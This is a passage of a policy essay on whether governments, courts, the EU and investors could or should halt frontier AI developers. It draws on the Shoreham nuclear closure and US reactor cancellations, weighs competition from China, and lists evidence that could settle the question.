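Statements by AI developers' own leaders are one of the best arguments outsiders have for intervening. In an essay published on 12 September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed outside evaluators inside each company, coordination across the industry on the pace of progress, and international cooperation. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed that the frontier needed pacing and promised to match Anthropic's commitment to outside evaluators.

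If executives mean this, each company may be willing to slow down but afraid that the others will not. A government that slowed all of them at once with a binding rule would remove much of that fear, and could expect less resistance than New York met from LILCO. But executives also have reasons to say this insincerely, because talk of caution may win over the public and delay stricter laws. Support for a specific law with penalties would be much stronger evidence of sincerity than an essay.

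Researchers who believe that AI can be restrained also cite nuclear power as a valuable technology that society held back. American utilities canceled 100 planned reactors, though no law forced them to, because protest, new safety rules, delays and rising costs made new reactors look like a bad investment. This is a more useful precedent than Shoreham for anyone who wants to slow AI, because it suggests that outsiders can succeed by making companies unwilling to start new projects, without having to close finished ones.

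The nuclear precedent is weaker than it first appears, partly because slower growth in demand, as well as safety concerns, led to many of the cancellations. Utilities could also supply the same electricity by burning coal, oil or gas, while a company that gives up on a better AI model may have no equally good substitute. France and later China went on building reactors, but this did not put American utilities out of business. A foreign AI model, however, can compete for an American developer's customers immediately.

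A technology can lose momentum within a decade even with rich companies and a supportive federal government behind it, as nuclear power did. The accident at Three Mile Island was a major reason. A comparable AI accident might persuade many states, the EU and investors to act together, although none of them could stop a developer alone. Political conditions already favour some action. In an NBC exit poll cited by Lau and colleagues, more than half of voters said that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice of candidate.

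### The case that they cannot, or should not

The main practical objection to stopping one AI developer is that its rivals could replace it. Stopping Shoreham left Long Island without 820 MW of capacity, and no competitor could build a reactor to replace it. If California stopped OpenAI, its customers could switch to Anthropic, Google or a Chinese developer the same day. Competitors could also hire OpenAI's researchers and rent much of the computing power it now rents. The world might end up with only slightly less AI, built by companies that might be more careless.

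The argument is strongest against action by one authority toward one company and weaker against a rule for the whole American industry, where it depends on how quickly China could catch up. The United States has some control over that, because Chinese developers want American chips, but the administration has used that control inconsistently. In December 2025 it agreed to let Nvidia sell a powerful chip to approved Chinese customers, and by May 2026 it had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, though none had yet shipped. If the administration really considered China's progress too dangerous to permit any American slowdown, it would have had good reason to refuse those sales.

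In September 2026 Trump said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", CBS News reported, and he vowed never to "stifle" AI. While he is president, the federal government is more likely to resist a state's attempt to stop a developer than to join it. New York closed Shoreham despite federal opposition, but only after LILCO had agreed to give up the plant.

Whether outsiders should stop AI projects is a separate question, and the industry's supporters point to large benefits from AI. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, estimates that overriding state AI laws would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion by 2035, mostly because faster AI adoption would raise tax revenue. The estimate depends on the association's own assumptions, and it compares different kinds of regulation rather than a world with AI and one without it.

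OpenAI makes a safety argument for continuing. Altman and the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, have written that broad access to AI lets society learn to withstand its dangers, much as better roads and seat belts made cars safer. The argument works for harms that people can notice and correct. It is less persuasive for the July attack, which came from models that were still in testing and not yet public, and spread through systems whose owners had not agreed to take part.

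The consequences of stopping an AI project are also harder to estimate than they were at Shoreham. An analyst in 1989 could compare the price of nuclear power with that of oil and be wrong by a factor of two or three. Nobody can estimate the value of a future AI model, or the chance that it causes a catastrophe, nearly that accurately. People who put that chance at 1 in 10 and people who put it at 1 in 100,000 will reach opposite conclusions from the same evidence, which so far has not been enough to change either group's mind.

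### Evidence that could settle the dispute

Several disputes now under way could show how much power outsiders have. The European Commission could open a formal investigation of OpenAI or Anthropic and then restrict a model. If the developer changed its training to keep the European market, the EU's power would extend well beyond Europe. If it withdrew the model from Europe and continued elsewhere, the objection about rivalry would look stronger.

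California's suit could show whether a court will control work inside an AI laboratory. A penalty would be weak evidence of that, because the company can afford to pay it. An order that barred OpenAI from training until an outside body had checked its safeguards would be the first real equivalent of the NRC's licence, particularly if it survived an appeal.

The length of the next pause and what the developer loses by it also matter. The pauses of 2026 lasted weeks and ended when the companies chose. If a developer paused for six months because an outside evaluator had not yet approved its safeguards, even as a rival released a better model, that would be strong evidence that voluntary restraint can survive competition. If it resumed as soon as a rival moved ahead, probably only a rule that bound both companies would work.

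If a large developer failed to raise money because of a safety order or a lawsuit while its revenue was still growing, that would be evidence that investors could stop an AI project. Comparing the gap between the best American and Chinese models before and after a long American pause would test the argument that a pause would help China catch up. If the gap barely changed, because Chinese developers had been copying American advances or lacked chips, a pause would give up much less of the American lead than its opponents claim.
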